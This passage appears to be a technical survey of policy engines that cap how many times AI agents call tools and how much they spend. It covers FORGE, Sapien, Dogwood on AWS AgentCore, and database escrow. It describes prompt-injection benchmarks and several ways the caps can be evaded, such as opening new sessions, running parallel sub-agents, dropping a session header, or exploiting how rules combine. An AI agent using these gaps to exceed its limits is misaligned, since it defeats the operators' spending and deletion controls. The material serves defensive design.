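The variable `e` identifies the edit, so two edits of equal size both count. The program is stratified because `scanned` is complete before the negation uses it, and `unscanned` is complete before the sum. This total can fall, unlike a count over the whole run, because a passing scan removes the lines it covers. The same form could express "at most three deletions since a person last approved one".

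This form of rule would need a change to work as a spending cap, because the sum includes recorded edits but not the edit under review. With 900 unscanned lines, FORGE would still allow an edit of 5,000 lines and block only the next one. A spending rule in this form would allow c6, because the total before it is only 2,000.

A failed scan can also leave the agent stuck. Suppose the scanner finds a flaw in 1,200 waiting lines. The agent has to edit the code to fix it, but the rule blocks every edit until a scan passes. Under the policy as printed, the agent can use only tools that don't count as edits, perhaps a shell command that reverts the change. A cap that resets should exempt the actions needed to reset it.

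FORGE records a dependency wherever one event may have influenced another. Palumbo and colleagues call superfluous dependencies conservative because they can lead to stronger blocking. This is true for a simple upper limit, where a superfluous dependency can only add a call to the count. But in the scan policy, a superfluous dependency of a scan on an edit would mark the edit as scanned and lower the count.

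### The sample limits in FORGE

The two whole-run limits could look like this, in the paper's simplified notation:

```
past_delete(e) :- CurrentDepends(e), ToolResult(e, "delete_file", _).
past_pay(e, x) :- CurrentDepends(e), ToolResult(e, "send_money", args),
                  x = argument(args, "amount").

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "delete_file"),
           n = count : { past_delete(_) }, n >= 3.
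Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_money"),
           s = sum x : { past_pay(_, x) },
           tool_arg(a, "amount") > 2500 - s.
```

`CurrentDepends(e)` holds for every event that the current action depends on. The rules count earlier calls and then check whether the new one would exceed the limit, so they refuse c6 and c7. The failed call c4 counts because an error message is also a result. To count only successful deletions, an author can test the text of the result, as the scan policy does for the word "PASS". Refused calls don't count, provided FORGE doesn't record its own refusals as tool results. Another rule should refuse payments that aren't positive.

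Some limits in the paper don't require counting. FORGE's policy for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, locks a shop order against further changes after a successful cancellation, return, exchange or change of items. Because the limit is one per order, the rule only has to check whether such a change has already been made. A failed attempt doesn't lock the order, so the agent can retry. In 1,368 retail trials, FORGE denied 15 calls under its rules on locking and the sequence of changes.

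Another policy uses a maximum to enforce a limit of one deletion. It comes from tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use text from a tool to try to redirect the agent. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy allows the agent to delete only the largest file in a listing. But after the deletion, a new listing has a new largest file, so an agent that alternated between listing and deleting could empty the folder.

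Palumbo and colleagues prevent this by denying the deletion if any listing so far selects a different file. Once two listings select different files, no file matches both, so FORGE blocks every further deletion. The rule would also block a legitimate first deletion if someone added a larger file between two listings.

### Payments outside the causal past

Several agents can act at once, so FORGE doesn't assume that all events in a run have a single order. One event comes before another if the same agent or tool produced them in that order, if the later one used a message or result from the earlier one, or if a chain of such steps connects them. The rules above count only events that come before the current call in this sense.

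This history is the right one for leaks, because an agent can't reveal a file's contents in an email if it couldn't have learned them. But a payment uses up a shared budget whether or not the other agents know about it.

Suppose `main` makes payment c1 for 1,000 and then starts `buyer` and `searcher`, which request payments c3 and c6 for 1,000 each at the same time. Neither agent has heard from the other, so the causal past of each request contains only c1. FORGE computes a total of 2,000 for each request and allows both, which brings the true total to 3,000. With ten such sub-agents, the true total would be 11,000. The rules would detect the overrun only when `main` had heard from the sub-agents and requested another payment.

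Counting every recorded payment, whether or not it is in the action's causal past, would help only partly. Before giving a verdict, FORGE waits for the records of all events in that past, but not for those of concurrent events. A concurrent payment would count only if its record arrived in time, so the same calls could receive different verdicts on different runs. If two payments were under review at the same moment, neither would be included in the other's count, because neither would have a result yet.

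A single agent can cause the same problem by requesting several calls in one turn. In the τ²-Bench tests, about 34% of the turns with tool calls in the airline tasks, and 20% in the retail tasks, contained more than one call, although the written policies for both domains allow only one at a time. The FORGE policies in those tests didn't enforce this limit. Enforcing it would put one agent's calls in order, but wouldn't order calls from different agents.

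What counts as a session also matters. In a test with agents that research drug safety, an approval to query a government database applied only to the agent instance that obtained it. Every delegation started a new session, and FORGE blocked 40 calls in 15 trials until the agents obtained fresh approval. A narrow session is cautious for approvals but would be lax for a deletion limit, because each delegation would restart the count from zero.

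FORGE's benchmarks provide little evidence about limits on totals. The AgentDojo policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but its rules check what the user asked for and where money or data goes. With 32 agents running at once, the median check on the airline tasks took 0.19 milliseconds measured on the policy server and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agent's program. The printed airline rules contain no aggregate, so these times don't show how long a sum over a large trace would take. Palumbo and colleagues leave to future work incremental evaluation, which could update a stored total instead of recomputing it.

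### Optional copies in Sapien

Sapien, the policy engine of Tiffany and colleagues, uses a new policy for each task. A language model writes it from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any outside data. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | first a, then b |
| `a + b` | either a or b |
| `a*` | a any number of times |
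| `a \|\| b` | both, with their steps interleaved in any order |
| `1` | no call |

Sapien allows a call if adding it to the calls so far could give the start of a sequence that the expression describes. A call that appears once in the expression, outside any loop, can therefore happen only once. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a to-do list asks the agent to forward an invoice and email a summary, and the resulting policy permits at most two calls that change anything.

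The language has no shorthand for "up to three times", so the policy needs three optional copies:

```
(1 + delete) . (1 + delete) . (1 + delete)
```

In the sample run, c2, c4 and c5 use up the copies, and Sapien refuses c7. A limit of 100 needs 100 copies.

Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton whose states record the agent's progress. If the agent may make up to three deletions, the automaton needs four states, one for each count from zero to three. If the agent may also make up to five payments, in any order relative to the deletions, the automaton needs a state for each of the 4 × 6 = 24 combinations, plus extra states from the translation. For $k$ tools with a limit of $N$ each, the number of combinations is $(N+1)^k$. Three tools with limits of 100 would need more than a million states, whereas a program with counters would store three numbers.

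The arrangement of the copies matters as well. After one deletion, the automaton could have matched it to any of the three copies, and Sapien keeps track of every possibility that could lead to a different result. If each copy stores its call in a variable of its own, 20 copies and 10 deletions give $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ possibilities. A nested expression avoids this, because the agent can reach a later copy only by using the earlier ones:

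```
1 + (delete . (1 + (delete . (1 + delete))))
```

### Adding up earlier turns of a loop

Copies alone can't enforce a spending limit, because a sum depends on the amounts. For this, a Sapien policy can use predicates, which are Python functions that check the arguments of a call. A policy can also use `@` to store completed calls in a variable. Inside a loop, the variable collects a list of records, each with the arguments and result of one call. In one of the paper's examples, a predicate searches such a list to make sure the agent forwards only an email it has read.

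A spending cap would need a predicate that reads the list its own loop is building:

```
(pay(amount=PREDICATE(in_budget))@payments)*

def in_budget(amount):
    past = globals().get("payments", [])
    spent = sum(p.args["amount"] for p in past)
    return amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 2500
```

Tiffany and colleagues don't discuss this use, but their account of the engine suggests that it works. Sapien checks each call against the stored variables and adds the new record only after the call returns. At c6, the list would contain c1 and c3, so the predicate would reject another 1,000. The paper doesn't specify whether the variable exists before the first turn, but `globals().get` should cover both cases because it supplies an empty list if the variable is missing.

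A loop with a predicate can also replace the optional copies, which avoids the large automaton and lets the rule's author choose what to count. With copies, the failed call c4 uses one up if the agent's program reports it to Sapien as completed. A predicate can instead check the results and count only successful deletions. There are two of these before c7, so it would allow a third.

A limit over a 5-minute window is harder, since the records contain arguments and results but no times. It would work only if the tools returned a timestamp. Parallel calls are again a risk, because Sapien's check doesn't change its stored state. If the agent's program checks two payments before either returns, both checks use the same list.

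Each policy covers one task, so the totals reset with the user's next request. A policy contains a cap only if the model that writes it includes one. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a broad request such as "handle my inbox" leads to a broad policy, which could well include an unlimited deletion loop. An organisation would need a separate monitor to enforce a fixed cap of 2,500 across all tasks.

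### Attacks on AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every language model that judged untrusted text. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The baseline was a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task.

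| Test | Attacks | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without any policy. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

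These results don't show how much counting contributes, because a Sapien policy restricts the tools, their order, their arguments and the number of calls at once, and the tests don't remove one restriction at a time. Most of the successful attacks, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was allowed to write, so better counting wouldn't stop them. The advantage over a tool list probably comes mainly from the checks on arguments, especially on Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed.

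### At least two contributors

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) applies aggregates to the data behind a database query instead of the agent's past calls. In one example, an agent prepares tax reports from many users' receipts. To protect privacy, every row it receives must combine receipts from at least two users, unless the agent runs with administrator rights. The policy counts the distinct user IDs among the receipts that contributed to each row, and the database removes the row if there is only one.

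A rule that requires a minimum number of contributors must count distinct users. Otherwise, one person's fifty receipts would count as fifty contributors, making the rule too permissive. A rule that sums spending must keep equal values separate, because merging them would lower the total and make that rule too permissive.

The count must not depend on how the database runs the query, either. Suppose a result combines row $t_1$ with rows $s_1$ and $s_2$. The database may compute it as $t_1 s_1 + t_1 s_2$ or as $t_1(s_1 + s_2)$. The two expressions are equivalent, but rows appear four times in the first and three times in the second. Summers and Wu therefore define policies over the list of combinations, here $t_1 s_1$ and $t_1 s_2$, which is the same for both expressions.

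"At least two contributors" is monotone, like "more than 2,500", but it serves as a permission instead of a reason to deny.

The framework can also enforce an upper limit on expenses by cancelling an entire insertion if its total exceeds the limit. If the agent submitted the three payments of the sample run as one insertion, the database would reject all three, whereas a monitor that checks one call at a time would allow the first two. The policy could include earlier insertions by referring to a one-row table that holds the running total.

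Recording the full origin of every row can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Passant, the system that enforces these policies, instead rewrites the query so that the database computes the policy's aggregates along with the answer. Summers and Wu report that this adds almost no overhead on five database systems. Passant doesn't yet handle recursive queries, so it couldn't follow a chain of sub-agents to find a shared budget.

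It also checks each query separately, which leaves a gap in the privacy rule. An agent could ask for the total spending of users A and B and get 700, then ask for the total of A, B and C and get 1,000. Both answers have enough contributors, but their difference reveals that C spent 300. To prevent this, a policy would have to compare the new query with earlier ones. Summers and Wu leave policies over an agent's whole series of actions to future work.

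## Dogwood: counts and sums over an agent session (August 2026)

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a policy check for agents in its Bedrock AgentCore platform. Agents reach their tools through a gateway, which checks each call against the policy before passing it on. At first, policies had to be written in Cedar, an access-control language that AWS had developed earlier. Cedar can't limit a total, so in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds counts and sums over an agent's earlier calls.

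### Why Cedar can't keep a running total

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, the rule's scope names the principals (who is acting), actions and resources it applies to. Optional conditions test their attributes or the context, which holds information about the environment. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

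According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request, whatever happened before. Because c1 and c6 both pay 1,000 to A, it can't allow c1 and refuse c6. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls Cedar "stateless by design" and leaves rules about sequences of actions to future work.

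An application could get around this by keeping the total itself and putting it into the context of each request, where a Cedar rule could compare it with 2,500. But like the call limit in Microsoft's policy file, the rule would work only if somebody wrote a correct counter outside it.

Cedar leaves out history to support formal verification by automated reasoning, which can prove that a property holds for every possible request. The Cedar project describes its language as the first built from the start for this purpose. Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language for this reason. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so an organisation gives up the analysis only when it adds a temporal condition.

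### How Dogwood adds history

Dogwood automates the workaround. Its interpreter evaluates each temporal condition on the agent's recorded events and writes the result into a field of the Cedar context. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

Dogwood's conditions come from metric first-order temporal logic, which Basin and colleagues extended with aggregates. InfoQ describes Dogwood's operators as macros over a subset of that logic. `formerly` corresponds to ONCE, while `count_within`, `count_distinct_within` and `sum_within` aggregate over a time window. AWS also acknowledges the connection by calling Dogwood "runtime verification for AI agents" in the title of its launch post.

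AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, part of the AgentCore documentation, writes counts and sums in a longer form. Adapted to the sample run, with shorter names, its call limit looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == "delete_file", resource == "my_gateway")
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint). where (
            formerly within 5m (
                "delete_file"::request{ eventResource: resource }
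                && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 3
};
```

The rule is easiest to read from the inside out:

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `"delete_file"::request{…}` | matches a request to delete a file |
| `eventResource: resource` | accepts only requests at the same gateway as the current call |
| `tp(t)` | stores the position of the matching event in `t` |
| `formerly within 5m` | searches the last 5 minutes, up to and including the current call |
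| `count for (t: Timepoint)` | counts the different values of `t` |
| `exists (n: Long)` and `== n` | give the count the name `n` |
| `n > 3` | makes the `forbid` apply from the fourth request on |

AgentCore refuses anything that no rule permits, so the policy also needs a plain `permit` for `delete_file`. AWS requires `eventResource: resource` in every event pattern. An agent that can delete files through two gateways therefore has a separate count at each.

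The budget rule has the same structure but sums an argument of the call:

```
forbid (principal, action == "send_money", resource == "my_gateway")
when temporal {
    exists (total: Long).
        (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
            formerly within 5m (
                "send_money"::request{ eventResource: resource,

input.amount: x }
                && tp(t)))) == total
        && total > 2500
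};
```

In the notation of Basin and colleagues, with $I$ for the last 5 minutes, the condition is roughly

$$\exists s.\ [\mathrm{SUM}_x\ x, t.\ \text{ONCE}_I\ (\mathrm{pay}(x) \land \mathrm{tp}(t))](s) \land s > 2500.$$

In this logic, the sum has one term for each distinct pair of $x$ and $t$. Payments c1, c3 and c6 give the pairs (1000, 1), (1000, 3) and (1000, 6), so the sum is 3,000 if all three are in the window. Without `tp(t)`, the three payments would count as a single 1,000, as in a Datalog sum without call identifiers. Each event also has a `requestId`, but AWS doesn't list it among the fields a rule can use, so the position $t$ has to serve as the call identifier.

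Leaving out the position can also be useful. If the call limit counted values of a file-name variable instead of `t`, it should return the number of distinct files, which is 3 at c7.

A rule groups a total by comparing a field of the earlier event with a field of the current call. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example that limits refunds to three per account in an hour. Its pattern contains `input.account: context.input.account`, so the rule counts only refunds for the account in the current request. Comparing recipients in the same way would give a total of 2,000 for A at c6. Unlike grouping in Datalog, this computes only one group at a time, which is enough for a monitor to decide on one call.

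### The sample run with two windows

Both rules allow all seven calls with a 5-minute window. With a 24-hour window, they refuse the last two:

| Call | Total being checked | 5 minutes | 24 hours | Verdict with 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | allow |
| c2 | deletions | 1 | 1 | allow |
| c3 | payments | 2,000 | 2,000 | allow |
| c4 | deletions | 2 | 2 | allow |
| c5 | deletions | 3 | 3 | allow |
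| c6 | payments | 2,000 | 3,000 | refuse |
| c7 | deletions | 3 | 4 | refuse |

The sample run lasts only eight minutes, so the 24-hour window gives the same totals as a count over the whole run.

AWS's budget example uses a different final comparison, `total >= 3000`. That comparison would give the same verdicts here, because the payments reach exactly 3,000 at c6. If c6 paid 700 instead, the total would be 2,700, so the 2,500 limit would still refuse the payment but AWS's version would allow it.

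As in the earlier spending rules, amounts must be positive. AWS's example schema requires only an integer, but an ordinary Cedar condition can forbid negative payments.

### Requests, responses and errors

AgentCore's event schema has three kinds of event for each tool. A `request` event means that the policy authorised the call, and a `response` event means that the tool returned successfully. An `error` event means that the policy refused the call or that the tool failed. The failed deletion c4 therefore has a `request` and an `error`, but no `response`. At c7, a count over 24 hours gives three different results:

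| Event in the rule | Calls counted at c7 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | c2, c4, c5, c7 | 4 |
| `response` | c2, c5 | 2 |
| `error` | c4 | 1 |

AWS's *Temporal policies*, another part of the documentation, specifies that a condition on the same action also covers the current request. The first count therefore includes c7 itself, so "more than 3" blocks the fourth call. An author who thought the rule counted only earlier calls might write `n >= 3`, which would block the third call.

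Changing `request` to `response` in the call limit makes it ignore failures. It also raises the effective limit by one, because the current call never has a response yet. With `n > 3`, the rule would refuse a deletion only after four others had succeeded. To allow at most three successful deletions, the rule needs `n >= 3`. That version allows c7, since only c2 and c5 have succeeded by then.

Including the current request can also make a rule useless. One of AWS's examples is a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer if another completed in the last minute. The rule has to match `response`, because with `request` every transfer would match itself and be forbidden.

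For a budget, though, `request` is the safer choice. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that sums responses allows all three, because none has completed and the total is still zero. Summing requests instead brings the total to $6,000 at the third transfer, so the rule refuses it.

This works because AgentCore allows only one authorization request at a time in each session, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Simultaneous requests therefore get an order, which the self-referring Datalog quota lacked, and each authorized payment counts before its tool has finished. However, a payment that later fails stays in the sum until it leaves the window.

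### Do refused calls count?

AWS's explanations conflict on whether a refused call counts as a `request`. According to the event schema, AgentCore records a `request` only for authorised calls and an `error` for refused ones. The post on natural-language policies treats every attempt as a `request` and says that a refund the policy refused still counts towards the limit of three.

Whether refused calls count affects the verdicts, as it did between the two Soufflé programs. For example, after the 24-hour rule has refused c6, a payment of 400 passes only if refused calls don't count.

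The difference is larger when an agent loops. Suppose it requests a deletion every minute under the limit of three deletions in 5 minutes. Both versions allow the requests at minutes 0, 1 and 2 and refuse the next one. If refused calls don't count, the agent can delete again from minute 6, when the first deletions have left the window. If they do count, each new attempt keeps the total above three, so AgentCore refuses every deletion until the agent pauses.

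Counting refused calls is better for stopping a loop but risky for a budget. An attacker who tricked the agent into making one request for 1,000,000 could block all its payments for 24 hours, because the refused amount would keep the total above the cap.

The schema is probably the more reliable description, because it defines the events and the documentation repeats the rule about refused calls elsewhere. An author can settle this by testing a refused payment followed by a smaller one.

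### Forbidding a high total or permitting a low one

The same cap can also be written as a `permit`. An AWS example permits a transfer only if the 24-hour total, including that transfer, is below 60,000. By itself, this rule refuses the same transfers as one that forbids totals of 60,000 or more.

A `forbid` and a conditional `permit` behave differently when the policy contains other rules. A `forbid` overrides every `permit`, but a `permit` that doesn't apply has no effect on the others. If a policy with a conditional `permit` also contains a plain `permit` for transfers, it will allow a transfer that takes the total to 67,000. So replacing a `forbid` with a conditional `permit` removes the cap unless the author also deletes the plain `permit`.

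AWS's walkthrough for a private bank has this problem. It caps total trades in a session at $60,000, so a $30,000 trade should be refused after earlier trades of $37,000. But the cap is a `permit`, and so is the rule that requires a recent market price, which permits any trade within 30 seconds of a price lookup. If the bank installed both, a trade over the cap would pass as long as the agent had just looked up a price. The cap has to be a `forbid`, or all the conditions have to be in one `permit`.

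The printed cap also mistakenly sums a `cost` argument of `get_market_price`, the price-lookup tool, instead of the amounts passed to `execute_trade`. If the lookup tool has no such argument, validation should reject the rule. If the tool does have one, the rule is valid but doesn't limit trading.

Validation can't catch that second case because it checks a rule's syntax and names. AWS leaves authors to check that the rule means what they intended. This matters especially for AWS's authoring tool, which uses a language model to translate written company rules into Dogwood. One written rule in AWS's example caps transfers at $50,000 in 12 hours without specifying whether failed attempts count. The generated Dogwood rule sums all `request` events and uses the condition `total > 50000`. AWS advises authors to state the window, the exact threshold, what the limit applies to, and whether it covers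 attempts or outcomes.

### Limits of 24 hours, three operators and 25 policies

AWS documents these quotas:

| Quota | Value |
|---|---|
| Longest time window | 24 hours |
| Temporal operators in one policy | 3 |
| Temporal policies in one policy engine | 25 |

AgentCore deletes events older than 24 hours, so a rule can cover a whole run only if the run lasts less than a day. An agent that keeps one session open for 30 days could delete 90 files despite a limit of three and spend 75,000 despite a cap of 2,500.

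The quota on operators could rule out a cap on net spending. AWS lists `count` and `sum` as temporal operators, along with `formerly within` and `since within`. If all of them count towards the quota, the budget rule uses two operators, and subtracting refunds would need another `sum` and another `formerly`, for a total of four. Separate rules can still limit payments and refunds.

The quota of 25 policies is enough for a call limit and a budget on each of a dozen tools. According to AWS's banking walkthrough, the price of a request includes the first 100 temporal policies per engine, which is more than the quota allows, so the quota may change.

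Changing the rules also erases the counts. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore invalidates all active sessions that use temporal policies on that engine. The next request in such a session fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. Suppose an agent has spent 2,000 when an administrator lowers the cap from 2,500 to 2,000. The agent can then spend another 2,000 in a new session.

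### A new session resets the count

The caller chooses a session ID and sends it in a header with each request. AgentCore combines this ID with the end user's identity, so two users who send the same ID still have separate histories. But one user can have any number of sessions, and no rule can add up calls across them.

Suppose the agent makes calls c1 to c3 of the sample run in one session and c4 to c7 in another. Under the 24-hour rules, the first session has one deletion and payments totaling 2,000, and the second has three deletions and payments totaling 1,000. AgentCore allows all seven calls. If the agent started a new session for every payment, no session's total would exceed 1,000.

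AWS warns that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller" and recommends it only for cooperative sessions. But its banking walkthrough says that nothing the agent does, and no bug in its code, can bypass the policies. This is true of the rules themselves, which run outside the agent, but not of a count if the agent's code chooses the session ID. A bug that creates a new ID after each error would reset the count even without an attack.

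How serious this is depends on who sets the header. A model that can only fill in tool arguments can't change it, even if an attacker controls what the model reads, but an agent that can write and run its own code might be able to. The operator can reduce the risk by having a trusted program set the ID, for example one fixed ID per user and day. But AgentCore authorises only one request at a time in each session, so a long shared session could slow parallel work. AWS recommends narrow sessions for this reason, but a narrow session makes the limit easier to escape.

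AWS's sources also conflict on what happens when the header is missing. According to the documentation, the request fails if the engine has a temporal policy. The banking walkthrough says AgentCore generates a new ID, which would give the request an empty history. In that case, an agent that always left out the header could make any number of payments of up to 2,500 each.

For sub-agents, the session replaces the recursive `under` relation. If `main`, `buyer`, `searcher` and `reader` all act for the same user with the same session ID, their payments count towards one budget. AgentCore forwards the necessary identity token automatically when a chain consists only of its own gateways and runtimes. Any other component has to forward the token itself, and sessions can't span AWS accounts or regions. A sub-agent that starts its own session gets a separate budget.

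AWS introduced Dogwood together with a separate rate limiter for the gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* presents the gateway as the place for limits that hold however an agent behaves. If the limiter identifies callers by user instead of session, it could slow down an agent that kept changing its session ID, because a new session wouldn't reset the limit. A limit on the rate of calls still wouldn't cap spending, because a few large payments can exceed a budget.

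### Speed, self-hosting and checking the rules

Evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log, as InfoQ notes, so a 24-hour sum in a busy session could be slower than a 5-minute one. AgentCore reports the time for each temporal evaluation in the `TemporalLatency` metric. The documentation gives no typical values, so customers have to time their own policies. InfoQ's article explains the design and its trade-offs but doesn't test the system.

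The open-source release included a reference interpreter that AWS intended for exploring and testing the language, not for production. Anyone who wants to run Dogwood independently also needs a log with trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. By late November 2026, AWS had also announced the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

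In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts agent policies and checks them with automated reasoning. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight flags conflicting rules and sends approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box. The article doesn't mention Dogwood or running totals, so it's unclear whether Greenlight's checks cover counts and sums, which Cedar's tools couldn't handle in August.

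Greenlight can also show which recorded calls a proposed rule would block. This could help an author find a missing `tp(t)` or an off-by-one threshold, if the recorded calls include equal payments and totals close to the limit.

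## Quotas, failed calls and parallel calls (from database escrow to Agenra)

A monitor can enforce a limit without checking past calls if it stores the number of permitted uses left, called a quota. Each admitted call takes one or more units from the quota. As with the step-numbered Datalog quota, the monitor needs to store just the latest number. This is safe only if calls arrive one at a time.

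### The race between check and record

Suppose an agent with a budget of 2,500 has made payment c1 and has 1,500 left. It then requests c3 and c6, of 1,000 each, at the same moment, and two copies of the monitor handle them:

| Step | Monitor for c3 | Monitor for c6 | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 1,500 | | 1,500 |
| 2 | | reads 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | allows c3, writes 500 | | 500 |
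| 4 | | allows c6, writes 500 | 500 |

The agent has now spent 3,000, but the stored balance is 500, so someone who checked only the balance would find nothing wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same outcome for two agents that both read "1 left" and both spend it. If each monitor had instead told the database to subtract 1,000, the balance would be −500, which would reveal the overrun, but only after both payments had gone out.

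*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this race in a small Python program whose concurrent sub-agents shared one budget. Without a lock, the sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that protected the budget, including one that used an ordinary Python counter with a lock, never exceeded it in 30 runs each. Khan built the program to trigger the race, so the results show that the mistake can happen and is easy to fix, but not how common it is.

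Khan also collected 110 reports about agent budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, and most of the rest are requests for budget controls or admissions that one is missing. Khan put 11 of the 110 in a category for delegation among several agents, though a second rater agreed only moderately with the categories. Because Khan searched for failures, the collection can't show how often parallel agents overspend in real use.

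The basic fix is to make the check and the subtraction one indivisible step. Whichever payment comes first then leaves 500, and the other fails the check. The subtraction also has to happen before the tool runs, because otherwise another payment could pass the check while the first was still under way. But the monitor has then subtracted the amount of a payment that may fail, so it needs a rule for adding that amount back.

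### Escrow: setting an amount aside

Databases faced this problem in the 1980s. They normally group changes into transactions. A transaction either commits, and all its changes take effect, or aborts, and none of them do. It usually locks the records it changes until it ends. If it runs for a long time, perhaps because it is waiting for a person, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

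O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), proposed setting the requested amount aside and leaving the record open to others. The database keeps three values for the balance: the lowest it could become, depending on which open transactions commit or abort, the highest it could become, and the value it will have if they all commit. A request succeeds only if the balance stays within its bounds in every case. For a budget that may not go below zero, the database therefore checks the lowest value:

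| Event | Lowest | If all commit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| c3 sets aside 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| c6 asks for 1,000 and fails | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| c3 commits | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| *or* c3 aborts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Request c6 fails because it would bring the lowest value to −500. This refusal may turn out to be unnecessary, since c3 could still abort, and the agent can then request c6 again. The method guarantees that a successful request will never fail later for lack of money.

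A transaction may use less than it set aside. If c3 turns out to cost 700, the commit returns the unused 300 and all three values become 800. A pending refund of 500 raises the highest value and the value if all commit, but not the lowest, so nobody can spend the money until the refund is final. Escrow can therefore enforce a cap on net spending, which a monotonic sum can't do because it doesn't accept negative amounts.

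A request can also require that a minimum balance remain. Suppose c3 succeeds on the condition that at least 400 remains, perhaps for shipping. While c3 is open, a further request for 200 fails because it would leave only 300. O'Neil doubts that such per-request conditions are worth the trouble, because they lapse when the transaction ends, and prefers fixed bounds set by an administrator.

O'Neil compares escrow with an earlier system, IMS Fast Path, which checks the balance when a program requests money and again when it commits, but subtracts the money only at commit. Both payments would pass the first check, and one would fail the second. A database can then undo everything the failed transaction did. An agent's payment may already have reached the recipient by then, so a monitor for agents needs a guarantee when the money is requested, as escrow provides.

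### Bounded counters: dividing the balance

Escrow in this form assumes that every request reaches the same record. Many cloud databases keep copies, called replicas, in several data centres, and contacting the others before each change can take hundreds of milliseconds. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a *bounded counter* that usually lets a replica change the counter without contacting the others. They treat the difference between the counter's value and its limit as a number of rights and divide these among the replicas, each of which can use only the rights it holds.

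Suppose two replicas each hold rights to 750 of the remaining 1,500. Neither can approve a payment of 1,000, although the remaining budget would cover it. If replica 1 transfers 250 of its rights, replica 2 holds 1,000 and can approve c6. Replica 1 then holds 500 and refuses c3.

To keep track of this, each replica stores a table $R$ and a list $U$. The entry $R_{ii}$ is the number of rights created at replica $i$, $R_{ij}$ is the number that $i$ has given to $j$, and $U_i$ is the number that $i$ has used. Replica $i$ holds

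$$R_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ji} - \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij} - U_i.$$

If replica 1 started with all 1,500 rights, it has given away 750 + 250 = 1,000 of them and holds 500. Replica 2 has received 1,000 and used 1,000, so it holds none.

The limit holds even when the replicas have outdated information. Only replica $i$ changes row $i$ of the table and entry $i$ of the list, so its record of the rights it has used or given away is always current. Its record of the rights others have sent it may be out of date, so its count of the rights it has left can be too low but never too high.

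When two replicas exchange their tables, each keeps the larger of the two values for every entry. This works because each entry only grows and has a single writer. The two machines in the Bloom example couldn't merge their deletion counts this way, because the counts covered different calls. With a bounded counter, the replicas need to coordinate only when they transfer rights. *Stingray* (2025), a design for blockchain payments, uses its own version of the counter to finalise payments from one account without network-wide agreement on their order.

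A main agent can divide a budget among its sub-agents in the same way. Khan's Rust library does this within one program. Splitting a budget produces two smaller budgets and uses up the original, and the compiler rejects a program that hands the same budget to two sub-agents. A Python counter with a lock gives the same protection at run time, but only if the programmer remembers to use the lock.

Dividing a budget can leave much of it unused. If ten sub-agents hold 150 each, none can make a payment of 200, even if the other nine never spend anything. Zhu and Wang show that some such loss is unavoidable. If agents can lose contact with each other, no protocol can make the same unit available to all of them without risking that two of them spend it. An agent can therefore keep working while cut off only if it holds its share exclusively.

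They also warn about double counting when an agent receives work from two others. Suppose `buyer` and `searcher` both refer to the same 1,500 units when they pass work to `reader`. If `reader` adds the two amounts, it gets a total of 3,000. Their protocol therefore combines budgets only after checking that they share no units, and it removes the originals in the same step.

### Calls with an unknown outcome

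When a transaction aborts, O'Neil's method returns everything the transaction set aside. This is safe in a database because the abort also cancels the change, but a failed call to an outside tool may still have taken effect.

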